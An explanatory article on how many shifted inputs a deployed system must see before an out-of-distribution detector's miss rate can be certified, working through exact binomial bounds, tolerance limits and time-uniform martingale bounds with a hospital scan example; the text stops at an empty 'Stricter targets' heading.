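# How many out-of-distribution inputs a deployed system must see before its detector can be trusted

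## Why a detector's misses can be measured only after deployment

A machine-learning model gives good answers on inputs like those in its training data and unpredictable answers on others. A classifier trained to label brain scans as healthy or Alzheimer's disease must choose one of those labels even when a scan shows a tumour, and it may well assign that label a high probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the model and flags inputs that look unlike the training data, so that a person can read them instead. Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the population that supplied the training data. We call these inputs "normal" and all others "shifted". A scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease is a normal input for this classifier, because "normal" here refers to the training population, not to health.

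A hospital's system might read 1,000 scans a day, about one of which is of a kind absent from the training data. The hospital wants its detector to miss at most 5% of these unfamiliar scans. Before launch, it can test the detector on thousands of normal scans but hardly any unfamiliar ones, because nobody knows yet which kinds will turn up.

### Two curves and a cut-off

A detector computes a number for each input, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Some scores use the classifier's own top probability; others measure how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. By the convention of Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, a high score means that the input looks normal, and the detector flags everything at or below the threshold λ. It can then go wrong in two ways:

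miss rate at λ = probability that a shifted input scores above λ

false-alarm rate at λ = probability that a normal input scores at or below λ

In a simple example, the scores of normal and shifted inputs follow two bell curves, centred on 4 and 0 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The detector's threshold lies between the two centres. The miss rate is the share of shifted inputs that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

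Most operators set the threshold using normal data alone, at the point where 95% of normal inputs pass, which is 2.36 in the picture. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the miss rate also depends on where the shifted curve lies. In the picture, the miss rate is just under 1%. With the same threshold, it would be 36% if the shifted curve were centred at 2, 74% if it were centred at 3, and 95% if the two curves coincided. The normal data and the false-alarm rate are the same in all four cases, so the hospital could not work out which case it is in from normal scans alone, however many it collected.

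Moving the threshold can always lower the miss rate, though this also flags more normal scans. With the shifted curve centred on 2, the hospital could cut its misses to 5% by moving the threshold to 3.64, but the detector would then flag 36% of normal scans, about 360 a day. The hospital can find that threshold only if it knows where the shifted curve lies.

### Which error is the "false positive"

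Papers use different names for a miss. Vishwakarma and colleagues treat a normal input as the "positive" case, so their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of shifted inputs that the detector lets pass, which is the miss rate. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that many detector papers use, does the same. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats shifted inputs as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm.

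Both versions report FPR@95. Under the 2022 convention, it is the share of shifted inputs that pass when 95% of normal inputs pass. Under the 2023 convention, read literally, it is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of shifted ones. (The two numbers are equal for two bell curves of equal width, so a toy example can hide the difference.) Some definitions combine the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, counts shifted inputs as positive and then defines FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of normal data are classified correctly. Read literally, that is 5% for every detector. The terms "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate" avoid this ambiguity, and a reader who sees an FPR elsewhere should check which of the two it is.

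### How often detectors miss

Vishwakarma and colleagues cite miss rates of 60 to 96% from the OpenOOD benchmark for thresholds that pass 95% of normal inputs. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, cite 32 to 91% from the same source, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the normal data. Both ranges come from the 2022 benchmark, so they don't describe current detectors.

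*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) tested 21 detectors on top of EVA02-L, the most accurate of its eight supervised image classifiers. Normal inputs were photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the field's standard image collection. The threshold accepted 95% of these photographs as normal in every test, and only the shifted images changed between tests.

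| Shifted images | Number | Lowest miss rate of 21 detectors | Detector that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | ViM |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places | 10,000 | 25.3% | NNGuide |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | NAC |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Detectors have improved since 2022 on the easier sets, but the spread in miss rates remains enormous, and the table makes detectors look better than an operator should expect. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector separately for each set, which requires labelled shifted images. Before launch, an operator has no such images and must commit to one detector, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that no single method performs best across datasets. Some test sets, however, make detectors look worse than they are. Several older collections contain stray images of ImageNet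 classes, and a detector that correctly passes one is counted as missing it. On three sets from which curators had removed the strays, the lowest miss rates were 12.2%, 16.9% and 18.8%.

The last row of the table is hard by design, because it uses shifted images that people had already mistaken for normal ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 in which they could identify an object from outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet's original labellers had labelled as an electric ray. No deployable combination of model and detector missed fewer than 51% of these images.

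Some detectors use a model that matches images to text, and compare each image with the names of the normal classes and with a second list of names for things outside them. When a language model guessed the second list, the best image-text model missed 51.3% of the 655 images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names of the shifted classes instead, the same model missed 6.0%. The model's internal features were good enough to tell the images apart, but the guessed list was made without knowing which shifted things would appear, and an operator does not know this before launch either.

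Detector rankings from natural images also transfer poorly to medical ones, as Gutbrod and colleagues found when they ran 24 detectors on tissue slides, frames from keyhole surgery and brain scans. One classifier of surgical instruments gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on normal frames, but 94% on frames of robotic instruments that were not in its training data. If the score is that probability, the shifted curve for those frames lies to the right of the normal one, so raising the threshold flags normal frames first.

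### Why a test set collected in advance does not settle it

The hospital could gather some unusual scans before launch and measure the miss rate on them, but the result would be reliable only for those scans. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that 655 images are enough to estimate the miss rate on a given collection to within 3.9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the lowest miss rates in their comparison range from 1.2% to 65.0% depending on the collection, so the choice of images matters far more than the sampling error. Adding more images of the wrong kind would reduce the sampling error but would not measure the miss rate on the unusual scans that arrive after launch.

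Using the worst known set as a pessimistic guess is more defensible, but a new set can still be worse. In that comparison, the worst figure among the older sets was 48.2%, and the new set exceeded it by almost 17 points. Methods that calibrate a detector from unlabelled traffic need stronger assumptions about that traffic to make up for the shortage of labels.

The relevant shifted inputs are therefore the ones that arrive at this hospital, and they arrive slowly. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which studied a model that outlines the liver on CT scans at a cancer centre in Houston. They looked for scans on which the model failed rather than shifted scans, but failures were just as rare. Three readers went through 400 patients' scans and found 13 failures. A detector based on disagreement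 among five copies of the model caught 10 of them, and the 95% interval for its catch rate was 50 to 100%.

Bennett and colleagues' best detector caught all 13 failures, and they give an interval of 100 to 100% for it. The interval has no width because they computed it by resampling the observed cases, and resampling 13 catches can never produce a miss. A detector that misses one failure in five would still catch 13 in a row about one time in 18. Bennett and colleagues stress how few failures they had, and point out that an update to the model may make the threshold invalid and force the search to start again.

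### The stream of inputs

Calculating how long the hospital must wait requires a model of how shifted inputs arrive. Vishwakarma et al. and Yamada et al. both use a simple model in which inputs arrive one at a time. Each input is shifted with probability γ, the shifted share, and otherwise normal, independently of the others. Shifted inputs are drawn at random from one fixed population and normal inputs from another. The operator doesn't know γ or either population.

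For the hospital, γ is 0.001, so a day's 1,000 scans include one shifted scan on average. About 37% of days have none, and about 26% have two or more. Over a year, about 365 shifted scans arrive. At the target miss rate of 5%, the detector would pass about 18 of them as normal. At a miss rate of 60%, the lower end of the range that Vishwakarma and colleagues cite, it would pass about 219.

The miss rate covers shifted inputs only, so it does not depend on how common they are. If unusual scans became twice as common, the best threshold would stay the same, but the detector would miss twice as many. A change in the normal scans would alter the number of false alarms but not the best threshold. At a given threshold, only a change in the shifted scans themselves can alter the miss rate.

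Independence is the assumption least likely to hold in a real hospital, because a new scanner or referral contract produces a run of similar unusual scans rather than isolated ones. Treating all shifted inputs as a single population is also a simplification, since a 5% overall miss rate can hide a rare kind of input that the detector misses every time.

### What it can mean to trust the detector

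The most basic requirement is a certificate, which is a statement, backed by labelled examples, that the miss rate at the threshold in use is no higher than the target α. Because the examples are a random sample and can mislead, a certificate comes with a failure probability δ, the accepted chance that it is wrong. The hospital sets both α and δ to 5%. This α allows up to one shifted scan in 20 to go undetected, while this δ means that a hospital that followed the procedure many times would end up with a threshold whose miss rate exceeds α in at most one case in 20. Both are separate from the 5% false-alarm rate under the usual rule.

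A certificate alone is easy to get, because a detector that flags every input has a miss rate of zero. The hospital has to begin this way, with people checking all 1,000 scans a day, a period known as the cold start. It wants the lowest threshold that still meets the target, which sends the fewest normal scans to people. In the bell-curve example with the shifted curve centred on 2, thresholds with true miss rates of 1% and 5% both qualify for a certificate, but the first flags 63% of normal scans and the second 36%. Vishwakarma and colleagues measure closeness to the best threshold by the gap in miss rate, so with a 5% target and a tolerance of one percentage point, a threshold must have a true miss rate between 4% and 5%. Their algorithm, which lowers the threshold as labels come in, reaches that range much later than it reaches its first certified threshold.

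Trust can also mean confidence that somebody would notice if the detector got worse. A certificate covers the shifted scans that have arrived so far. If next year's are harder to tell from normal ones, the miss rate rises but the false-alarm rate doesn't change, and neither does anything on the hospital's screens. To notice the extra misses, people must keep labelling some of the scans that the detector passes. Vishwakarma and colleagues send each passed input to an expert with a small fixed probability, the audit probability p, and declare a change when the estimated miss rate exceeds the target by more than the estimate's margin of error.

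Calculating the wait for a certificate takes two steps. The first is to find k, the number of labelled shifted inputs the certificate requires. For a single check of one threshold, k depends on the target and the failure probability, but not on how rare shifted inputs are. The second is to find how many inputs of all kinds must pass before k shifted ones arrive, which on average is k divided by γ, the fraction of inputs that are shifted. For the hospital, each labelled shifted scan the certificate requires adds an average of 1,000 scans to the wait, or about one day.

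## The number of shifted inputs needed for a single check

Suppose the hospital picks a threshold before launch and then waits for shifted scans to test it on. During the cold start, people read every scan, so they find the shifted ones regardless of the detector's score and can count how many this threshold would have let through. The hospital looks at the count once, at a sample size it chose beforehand (looking after every new scan takes more data). It needs the fewest shifted scans to certify the threshold if that count is zero.

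If the true miss rate is exactly α, each shifted scan has probability 1 − α of scoring at or below the threshold, and k independent scans all do so with probability (1 − α)^k. At a higher miss rate, a clean run is even less likely. A hospital that certifies only after a clean run therefore passes a bad threshold with probability at most (1 − α)^k, and it needs this to be no more than δ:

(1 − α)^k ≤ δ, which means k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

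With α and δ both at 5%, the check needs 59 scans, which leave a 4.8% chance of a wrong certificate. With 58, the chance is 5.1%. If δ stays at 5%, a 1% target takes 299 scans and a 0.1% target takes 2,995, so a target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many scans. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional scans. With the target kept at 5%, cutting δ to 1% raises the count from 59 to 90, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the count to 135.

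### The rule of three

At 95% confidence, the required count is about 3/α, because ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3 and ln(1 − α) is close to −α for small α. Conversely, if k scans produce no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/k with the same confidence. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly conservative, giving a limit of 5.08% for 59 scans when the exact limit is 4.95%.

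The exact limit is 1 − δ^(1/k). Carter and Woolson (2004) derived it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with cisplatin and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older warning against being too optimistic about a diagnostic test that has no false negatives in a small study. Bennett and colleagues' liver-scan detector caught all 13 failures, so the exact upper limit on its miss rate is 20.6%.

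An upper limit of this kind mostly reflects how little data there is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should apply the rule when they assign a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after the trials. The assigned frequency can be well above the true one. Likewise, a perfect detector tested on only ten shifted scans gets an upper limit of 26% on its miss rate.

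### Allowing a few misses

A hospital that sees one miss in its first 59 shifted scans has not shown that the detector is bad, only that it needs a larger sample. The chance of m or fewer misses among k scans, when the true miss rate is α, is a binomial sum:

P(at most m misses) = Σ (k choose j) α^j (1 − α)^(k−j), for j from 0 to m

The hospital can certify the threshold if this sum is at most δ. This gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. The hospital needs 93 scans if it allows one miss, 124 if it allows two and 153 if it allows three. It must choose one of these plans in advance, because extending the sample whenever a miss turns up amounts to checking repeatedly.

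The calculation assumes nothing about the detector's scores. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence between examples its only unverifiable assumption. The hospital must also commit to the detector and the threshold before it sees the test scans. Langford argued against the common shortcut of treating the number of errors as if it followed a bell curve and taking two standard deviations either side. When there are no errors, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width.

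Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in tests of language models, and also found that bell-curve intervals generally contain the true accuracy too rarely when samples are small. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the bell-curve method contained it only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice and prefer either the Wilson interval, which corrects the bell-curve method, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

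The extra width is worth keeping for a certificate. If the detector misses nothing, a one-sided Wilson bound would certify the 5% target after 52 scans and the Bayesian bound after 58. But a threshold with a true miss rate just above 5% has a 6.9% chance of passing the 52-scan test, and the hospital accepts at most a 5% chance. The simulations averaged over true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the hospital needs that limit to hold at whatever miss rate its detector actually has.

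### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for 600

Many proofs about learning algorithms use a simpler tool, Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that the observed miss rate falls short of the true one by ε or more to exp(−2kε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

k = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

which for a margin of 5 percentage points comes to 600 scans. Even if the detector catches every one of them, fewer than 600 would not certify a 5% target, so the hospital would collect ten times as many scans as it needs. The gap widens for stricter targets, because the margin enters as a square: a 1% target takes 14,979 scans by Hoeffding and 299 by the exact method.

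Hoeffding's inequality is correct, but it allows for the worst case, in which misses are as common as catches and the count varies most. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% and 0.0475 when q is 5%, so a count of rare misses varies much less than the inequality allows for. The difference is small in the middle of the range. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100, the Hoeffding interval runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact one from 30% to 47%. But an operator who wants few misses is always working near zero, where the inequality most overstates the number of inputs needed. The waiting time that Vishwakarma and colleagues prove for their algorithm also grows with 1/α², so it has the same weakness at strict targets.

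### Good detectors that fail the test

The count of 59 protects the hospital against certifying a bad threshold, but it gives little protection against rejecting a good one. If a detector truly misses 2% of shifted scans, which is well inside the target, it has a clean run of 59 with probability 0.98^59, or about 30%. Seven times in ten the hospital would refuse to certify it. Larger samples with a few misses allowed do better:

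| Misses allowed | Shifted scans needed | Passes if true miss rate is 2% | Passes if true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 96% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% | 99% |

In every row, a bad threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. A hospital that wants a detector with a 2% miss rate to have at least an 80% chance of passing needs 234 shifted scans, four times the minimum.

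Information theory explains why the number is of this size. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, measures how easily data can separate two probabilities. For a true miss rate q and a rival value p it is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Each labelled scan counts as evidence for one value or the other. A catch favours 2% over 5% very slightly, by a factor of 0.98/0.95, and a miss favours 5% by a factor of 2.5. KL(q‖p) is the average of the logarithm of that factor when q is the truth. For 2% against 5% it is about 0.012 per scan. To make the evidence 20 to 1, matching a failure probability of 1 in 20, the hospital needs a total of ln 20, or about 3. Dividing gives the scale

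k ≈ ln(1/δ) / KL(q‖α)

which is about 250 scans. It is a guide to size rather than a strict minimum, since the 124-scan plan already passes such a detector more often than not. If q is zero, the formula reduces exactly to the one for a clean run.

The number of shifted scans needed rises steeply as the detector's true miss rate approaches the 5% limit. A check takes about 120 scans if the detector misses 1%, about 610 if it misses 3%, and about 2,660 if it misses 4%. A hospital that wants to run its detector close to the limit to keep false alarms down will therefore need many more scans to check it.

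KL divergence also bounds the chance of observing a miss rate of q or lower in k scans when the true rate is p. Langford shows that this chance is at most exp(−k·KL(q‖p)). With one miss, this bound certifies the target at 113 scans, compared with 93 for the exact sum and 639 for Hoeffding's inequality. Replacing KL(q‖p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)² gives Hoeffding's formula. For telling 2% from 5%, that substitution raises the scale from about 250 scans to about 1,660. A computer can evaluate the exact sum instantly, so a single check needs neither approximation, but the KL bound is much easier to extend to harder problems.

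### Letting the data choose the threshold

So far the hospital has fixed a threshold and then tested it. It can also collect shifted scans first and set the threshold from their scores. An obvious way is to choose a threshold that misses 5% of the collected scans. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class whose error they wanted to limit. The true error exceeded 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, failed about as often. Failure can be more likely in small samples. If the threshold misses exactly five of 100 shifted scans, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in 62% of cases.

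A safer threshold is the highest of the k shifted scores, which belongs to the scan that looked most normal. The true miss rate there exceeds α only if none of the k scans came from the highest-scoring α share of the shifted population. That happens with probability (1 − α)^k, the same expression as before. With 59 shifted scans, the hospital can therefore certify the highest score as its threshold, whatever the scores are. If the detector is poor, this threshold will cause more false alarms.

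Statisticians call such a cut-off a tolerance limit, meaning a value computed from a sample that, with a stated confidence, has at least a stated share of the population on one side of it. Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how to read one off the sorted sample, whose members go by the name of order statistics. Moving down the sorted list follows the binomial sum: 93 scans allow the second-highest score, 124 the third-highest. Tong and colleagues built their method for classifiers on the same calculation and also arrive at a minimum of 59. (They give two further minimums, 45 and 29, but attach them to the wrong settings. A 10% target with a 5% failure probability needs 29, and a 5% target with a 10% failure probability needs 45.)

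These results hold for any continuous distribution of scores, because only the ranks matter. If the threshold is the highest of k shifted scores, its true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and k, which has mean 1/(k + 1). With 59 scans, the average miss rate is 1.7%, well below the 5% the hospital would accept, so the threshold is usually much higher than necessary. If the threshold is instead the (m + 1)th highest score, the parameters are m + 1 and k − m.

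In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, the best threshold flags 36% of normal scans. The table gives the median result when the hospital sets the threshold from data.

| Shifted scans collected | Threshold at | Median true miss rate | Normal scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest score | 1.2% | 61% |
| 93 | 2nd highest | 1.8% | 54% |
| 124 | 3rd highest | 2.1% | 51% |
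| 234 | 7th highest | 2.8% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 41% |

After the first certificate, at 59 scans, the hospital no longer has to read every scan. Later scans mostly lower the false-alarm rate, but they also make the result depend less on chance. With 59 scans, nine hospitals in ten would get a true miss rate between 0.09% and 4.95%, and the false-alarm rate could range from 87% down to 36%.

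The threshold also improves only in steps. Between 59 and 92 scans, the rule still sets it at the highest score, which can only rise as scans arrive. At 92 scans, the median false-alarm rate would be 67%, and the real chance of a wrong certificate would be under 1%, though the hospital allows 5%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of Wilks's method. It is better for the hospital to keep the threshold from its first 59 scans until a planned recalculation at 93 or more.

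Nuclear engineers have long used these numbers to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation with varied inputs before taking the highest result as a safety limit. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute introduced the method to the field in the early 1990s. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) compared the 59-run limit with a known 95th percentile of 1.645. The limit was 2.313, about 41% too high. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that the limit from the highest run fluctuated by as much as the uncertainty itself, and advised using the third-highest result or a lower one, which takes at least 124 runs. Going from 59 to 124 is harder for a hospital, which has to wait for 65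 more unusual patients instead of running more simulations.

### Why fewer than 59 will not do

With 58 or fewer shifted scans, none of their scores passes the test, not even the highest. Using a more sophisticated formula to choose the threshold doesn't help. Suppose slightly more than 5% of shifted scans form a clump whose scores are higher than any threshold the formula would choose without a scan from the clump in its sample. With 58 scans, the chance that none comes from the clump is about 5.1%, in which case the formula returns a threshold with a miss rate above 5%. The hospital cannot rule out such a clump from the scores it has. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a more general result by the statistician Herbert Robbins, that only order statistics can supply tolerance limits valid for every distribution.

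A hospital needs fewer shifted scans if it is willing to assume how their scores are distributed. If the scores followed a bell curve, ten scans would be enough to compute a limit, set at 2.9 sample standard deviations above their average. The certificate would then depend on the extreme upper tail of that curve, about which ten scans provide almost no information. A kind of shifted scan that resembles the training data would score in that tail and could invalidate the certificate.

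The detector must also not have been trained on the 59 scans. If the hospital uses its shifted scans to train a better scoring method, it needs others to set the threshold. Tong and colleagues split their data in half for this reason. In one of their applications, forecasting mass killings by governments, only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded the start of a mass killing, so the split left 30 for setting the threshold. Even at a failure probability of 10%, 30 examples are too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4%. Tong and colleagues suggest a target miss rate of 20% for these data.

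### The false-alarm side

Everything above has a mirror image for false alarms, and there the hospital has no shortage of data. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a method known as conformal calibration. They set aside n normal inputs and give each new input a conformal p-value. When high scores mean normal, this is

p-value = (1 + number of set-aside inputs that score as low or lower) / (n + 1)

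Flagging every input with a p-value of 5% or less keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average across the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The rate for any one set again follows a Beta distribution. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images, as many scans as the hospital collects in five days. With sets of that size, the 5% cut-off gives a true false-alarm rate between about 4.4% and 5.6% for 95% of sets. Magesh and colleagues also tighten the cut-off so that, with high probability, the rate stays within the limit for the particular set in use.

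Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that normal data give no comparable guarantee for misses, and miss rates varied widely in their experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and the false-alarm rate at 10%, one standard score on one network missed 3% of the shifted images from a set of indoor and outdoor scenes and 58% of those from a set of house numbers. Combining nine scores reduced the miss rates to between 2% and 5% across four shifted sets, but they measured this improvement only on those sets.

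Calibration also cannot remove the overlap between the two score distributions. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) controls both kinds of error at once by adding a third answer, "undecided", for scores between two thresholds. Its error limits apply only to cases that get a definite answer. People would still have to read the hospital's undecided scans. The method also needs labelled examples of both classes, so the rarer class would still determine how soon there are enough examples.

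Conformal calibration also works on shifted scans. Setting the threshold at the highest of 19 shifted scores gives an average miss rate of 1/20, exactly the target, but that average is taken over many hospitals, each with its own 19 scans. For any one hospital, the chance that the true miss rate is above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes another 40 scans, for a total of 59.

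## Checking after every input

The counts so far are for a hospital that looks at its results once, at a sample size it fixed in advance. But during the cold start, the hospital will want to recalculate after every label and relax the checking as soon as the results are good enough.

### Why repeating the test breaks its guarantee

Take a threshold whose true miss rate is just above 5%, so that any certificate for it would be wrong. The hospital plans to certify it after 59 shifted scans with no misses. If a miss turns up, the hospital carries on to 93 scans and certifies if there is still only one, then to 124 with two, and so on through the plans in the previous section. Each plan on its own would pass this threshold at most 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them has passed it is 4.8% after 59 scans, 7.5% after 93, 10.6% after 153 and 13.5% after 234. (Recalculating between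 these counts makes no difference, because a threshold can only start to qualify at one of them.)

The chance that the average has strayed outside a single-check margin at least once keeps rising towards 100%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin proved for coin tosses. If heads counts +1 and tails −1, the running total after n tosses keeps returning to a distance of about √(2n ln ln n) from zero, however long the tossing goes on. The average therefore keeps straying from its true value by about √(2 ln ln n / n). A single-check margin shrinks slightly faster, like 1/√n, so the average eventually strays outside it. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) likewise proved that when an operator recalculates thresholds as data accumulate, using margins designed for a single check, the true error rate exceeds the target infinitely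 often.

### Bounds that hold at all times

The hospital needs a time-uniform bound, also called a confidence sequence, which has at most a probability δ of ever being wrong over the life of the system. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that this is equivalent to a bound that is valid whenever the operator decides to stop, even if the data prompted the decision.

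Most such bounds are based on martingales. A martingale is a sequence of random values whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. If the expected next value is never higher than the current one, the sequence is a supermartingale. The number of misses among k shifted scans, minus the number expected at the true miss rate, is a martingale.

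In 1939 Jean Ville proved the inequality that makes them useful here. If a gambler starts with £1, can never go into debt and plays a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever reaching £1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 5%, the target is £20. A gambler who stops at £20 would still have at most £1 on average, and so could not reach £20 more than one time in 20. The inequality covers the entire future of the game, so it holds however often anyone checks the gambler's money.

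### The algorithm, step by step

Vishwakarma and colleagues built their algorithm on a martingale bound. It works as follows:

1. The threshold starts at infinity, so the system flags every input and a person labels it.
2. When a new input arrives, the system compares its score with the current threshold. If the score is at or below the threshold, a person labels the input. Otherwise the model handles it alone, except that with a small audit probability p a person labels it anyway.
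3. From the shifted inputs labelled so far, the system estimates the miss rate at each threshold on a fixed grid. During the cold start, the estimate is simply the share of those inputs that score above the threshold. Later, inputs found by audit count for more.
4. The system adds a safety margin, ψ, to every estimate.
5. It adopts the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus ψ is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, people go on checking everything.

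It repeats steps 2 to 5 for every input. An estimate can't be negative, so no threshold can qualify until ψ itself has fallen to α. The length of the cold start therefore depends almost entirely on how fast ψ shrinks. The formula is

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] )

where N is the number of labelled shifted inputs and L is the number of thresholds on the grid. The factor c is 1 during the cold start and grows once some labels come from audits.

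The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm and grows very slowly. As N goes from 1,000 to 17,000, ln ln(3N/2) rises only from 2.0 to 2.3. The L corrects for the number of thresholds tried. The underlying theorem covers one threshold at a time, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use a union bound, which gives each threshold an equal share of the failure probability.

That theorem comes from Balsubramani (2014), *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration*. Vishwakarma and colleagues needed a martingale result because, after the cold start, earlier labels influence the threshold, which affects which inputs get labelled next. The labelled inputs are therefore not an independent sample, but the accumulated error of the estimate is still a martingale.

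The guarantee also has a burn-in condition. It applies only once

cN ≥ 173 ln(8/δ)

which takes 879 shifted scans for the hospital's 5% failure probability, or 639 for the 20% that Vishwakarma and colleagues used in their experiments. (The constant may be too small. Balsubramani states it as 173, but the more detailed version of the same theorem works out at 272.)

### How many shifted inputs the proved margin needs

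The theorem of Vishwakarma and colleagues assigns half of the failure probability to ψ and the other half to the random arrival of shifted inputs, so δ/2 replaces δ in the formula. Setting ψ equal to α during the cold start then gives

N = (3/α²) × [2 ln ln(3N/2) + ln(4L/δ)]

N appears on both sides, but repeated substitution converges within a few rounds. With a 5% target, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 20%, N is about 17,450 shifted inputs. With the hospital's δ of 5%, N is about 19,140, which would take 52 years to collect at one shifted scan a day. The burn-in doesn't matter at this scale, because ψ is still 23 percentage points after 879 scans. Making the grid ten times finer adds about 2,800 scans.

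The paper's appendix also gives a closed formula for a sufficient count, as Lemma 5. For the cold start, the printed version is

N = (10/α²) × ln( (L/δ) × ln(5/α) )

The derivation below the printed formula gives constants of 30 and 15 instead of 10 and 5, so the formula is missing a factor of 3. With δ halved as before, the printed formula gives about 43,000 shifted inputs for the 20% setting, and the corrected one gives about 131,000. Both are above the 17,450 at which ψ actually reaches 5%, so the error doesn't undermine the safety guarantee in this case. But the main theorem takes its constants from this lemma, so its waiting time should be about three times as long as those constants imply.

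### Why the experiments start so much sooner

Vishwakarma and colleagues reached the first certified threshold in simulations with far fewer inputs than the proved requirement. They drew scores for normal and shifted inputs from two bell curves, made 20% of inputs shifted, and ran the algorithm ten times. On average, people stopped checking everything after 1,770 inputs, about 354 of them shifted. Those 354 are a fiftieth of the proved requirement and fewer than the burn-in of 639.

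The experiments used a different margin:

0.5 × √( (c/N) × [ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)] )

It has the same shape as ψ, but with smaller constants and no correction for the number of thresholds. For δ = 20%, it falls to 5% after about 332 shifted inputs.

Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the constants by simulation. They tossed a fair coin 10,000 times, and after each toss checked whether the true probability of heads lay within the margin of the observed share. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of constants and picked a combination whose average failure rate was below 5%. (They report trying values between 1.5 and 4.75 for the constant inside the double logarithm, although the value they use is 0.75.)

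The theorem gives a time-uniform bound, which limits the share of runs in which the margin ever fails. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average failure rate over tosses. A margin that failed on 4% of the tosses in every run would pass a test that averages over tosses, even though every run would have failed at some point. For a fair coin and δ = 20%, the tuned margin is about 1.9 standard deviations wide between 1,000 and 10,000 tosses, close to the 1.96 of an ordinary single-check interval. It is certain to fail eventually for a fair coin, because its coefficient on the double logarithm inside the square root is 0.25, and the law of the iterated logarithm requires at least 0.5.

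The tuned margin is much safer at the miss rates that matter here, though. A count of misses at a 5% rate varies far less than a count of heads, so the same margin is more than four standard deviations wide, and the required coefficient drops to 0.095. This probably explains why the miss rate stayed below 5% in the experiments. It also stayed below 5% with a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid only for a single check, but exceeded 5% with no margin. The tuned margin may well be sound for a 5% target, but neither the theorem nor the coin simulations establishes that.

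The first certified threshold was also far from the best one. The algorithm needed an average of 40,240 inputs, about 8,050 of them shifted, to get within one percentage point of the target miss rate. The total number of inputs needed varied widely between runs.

### Stricter targets

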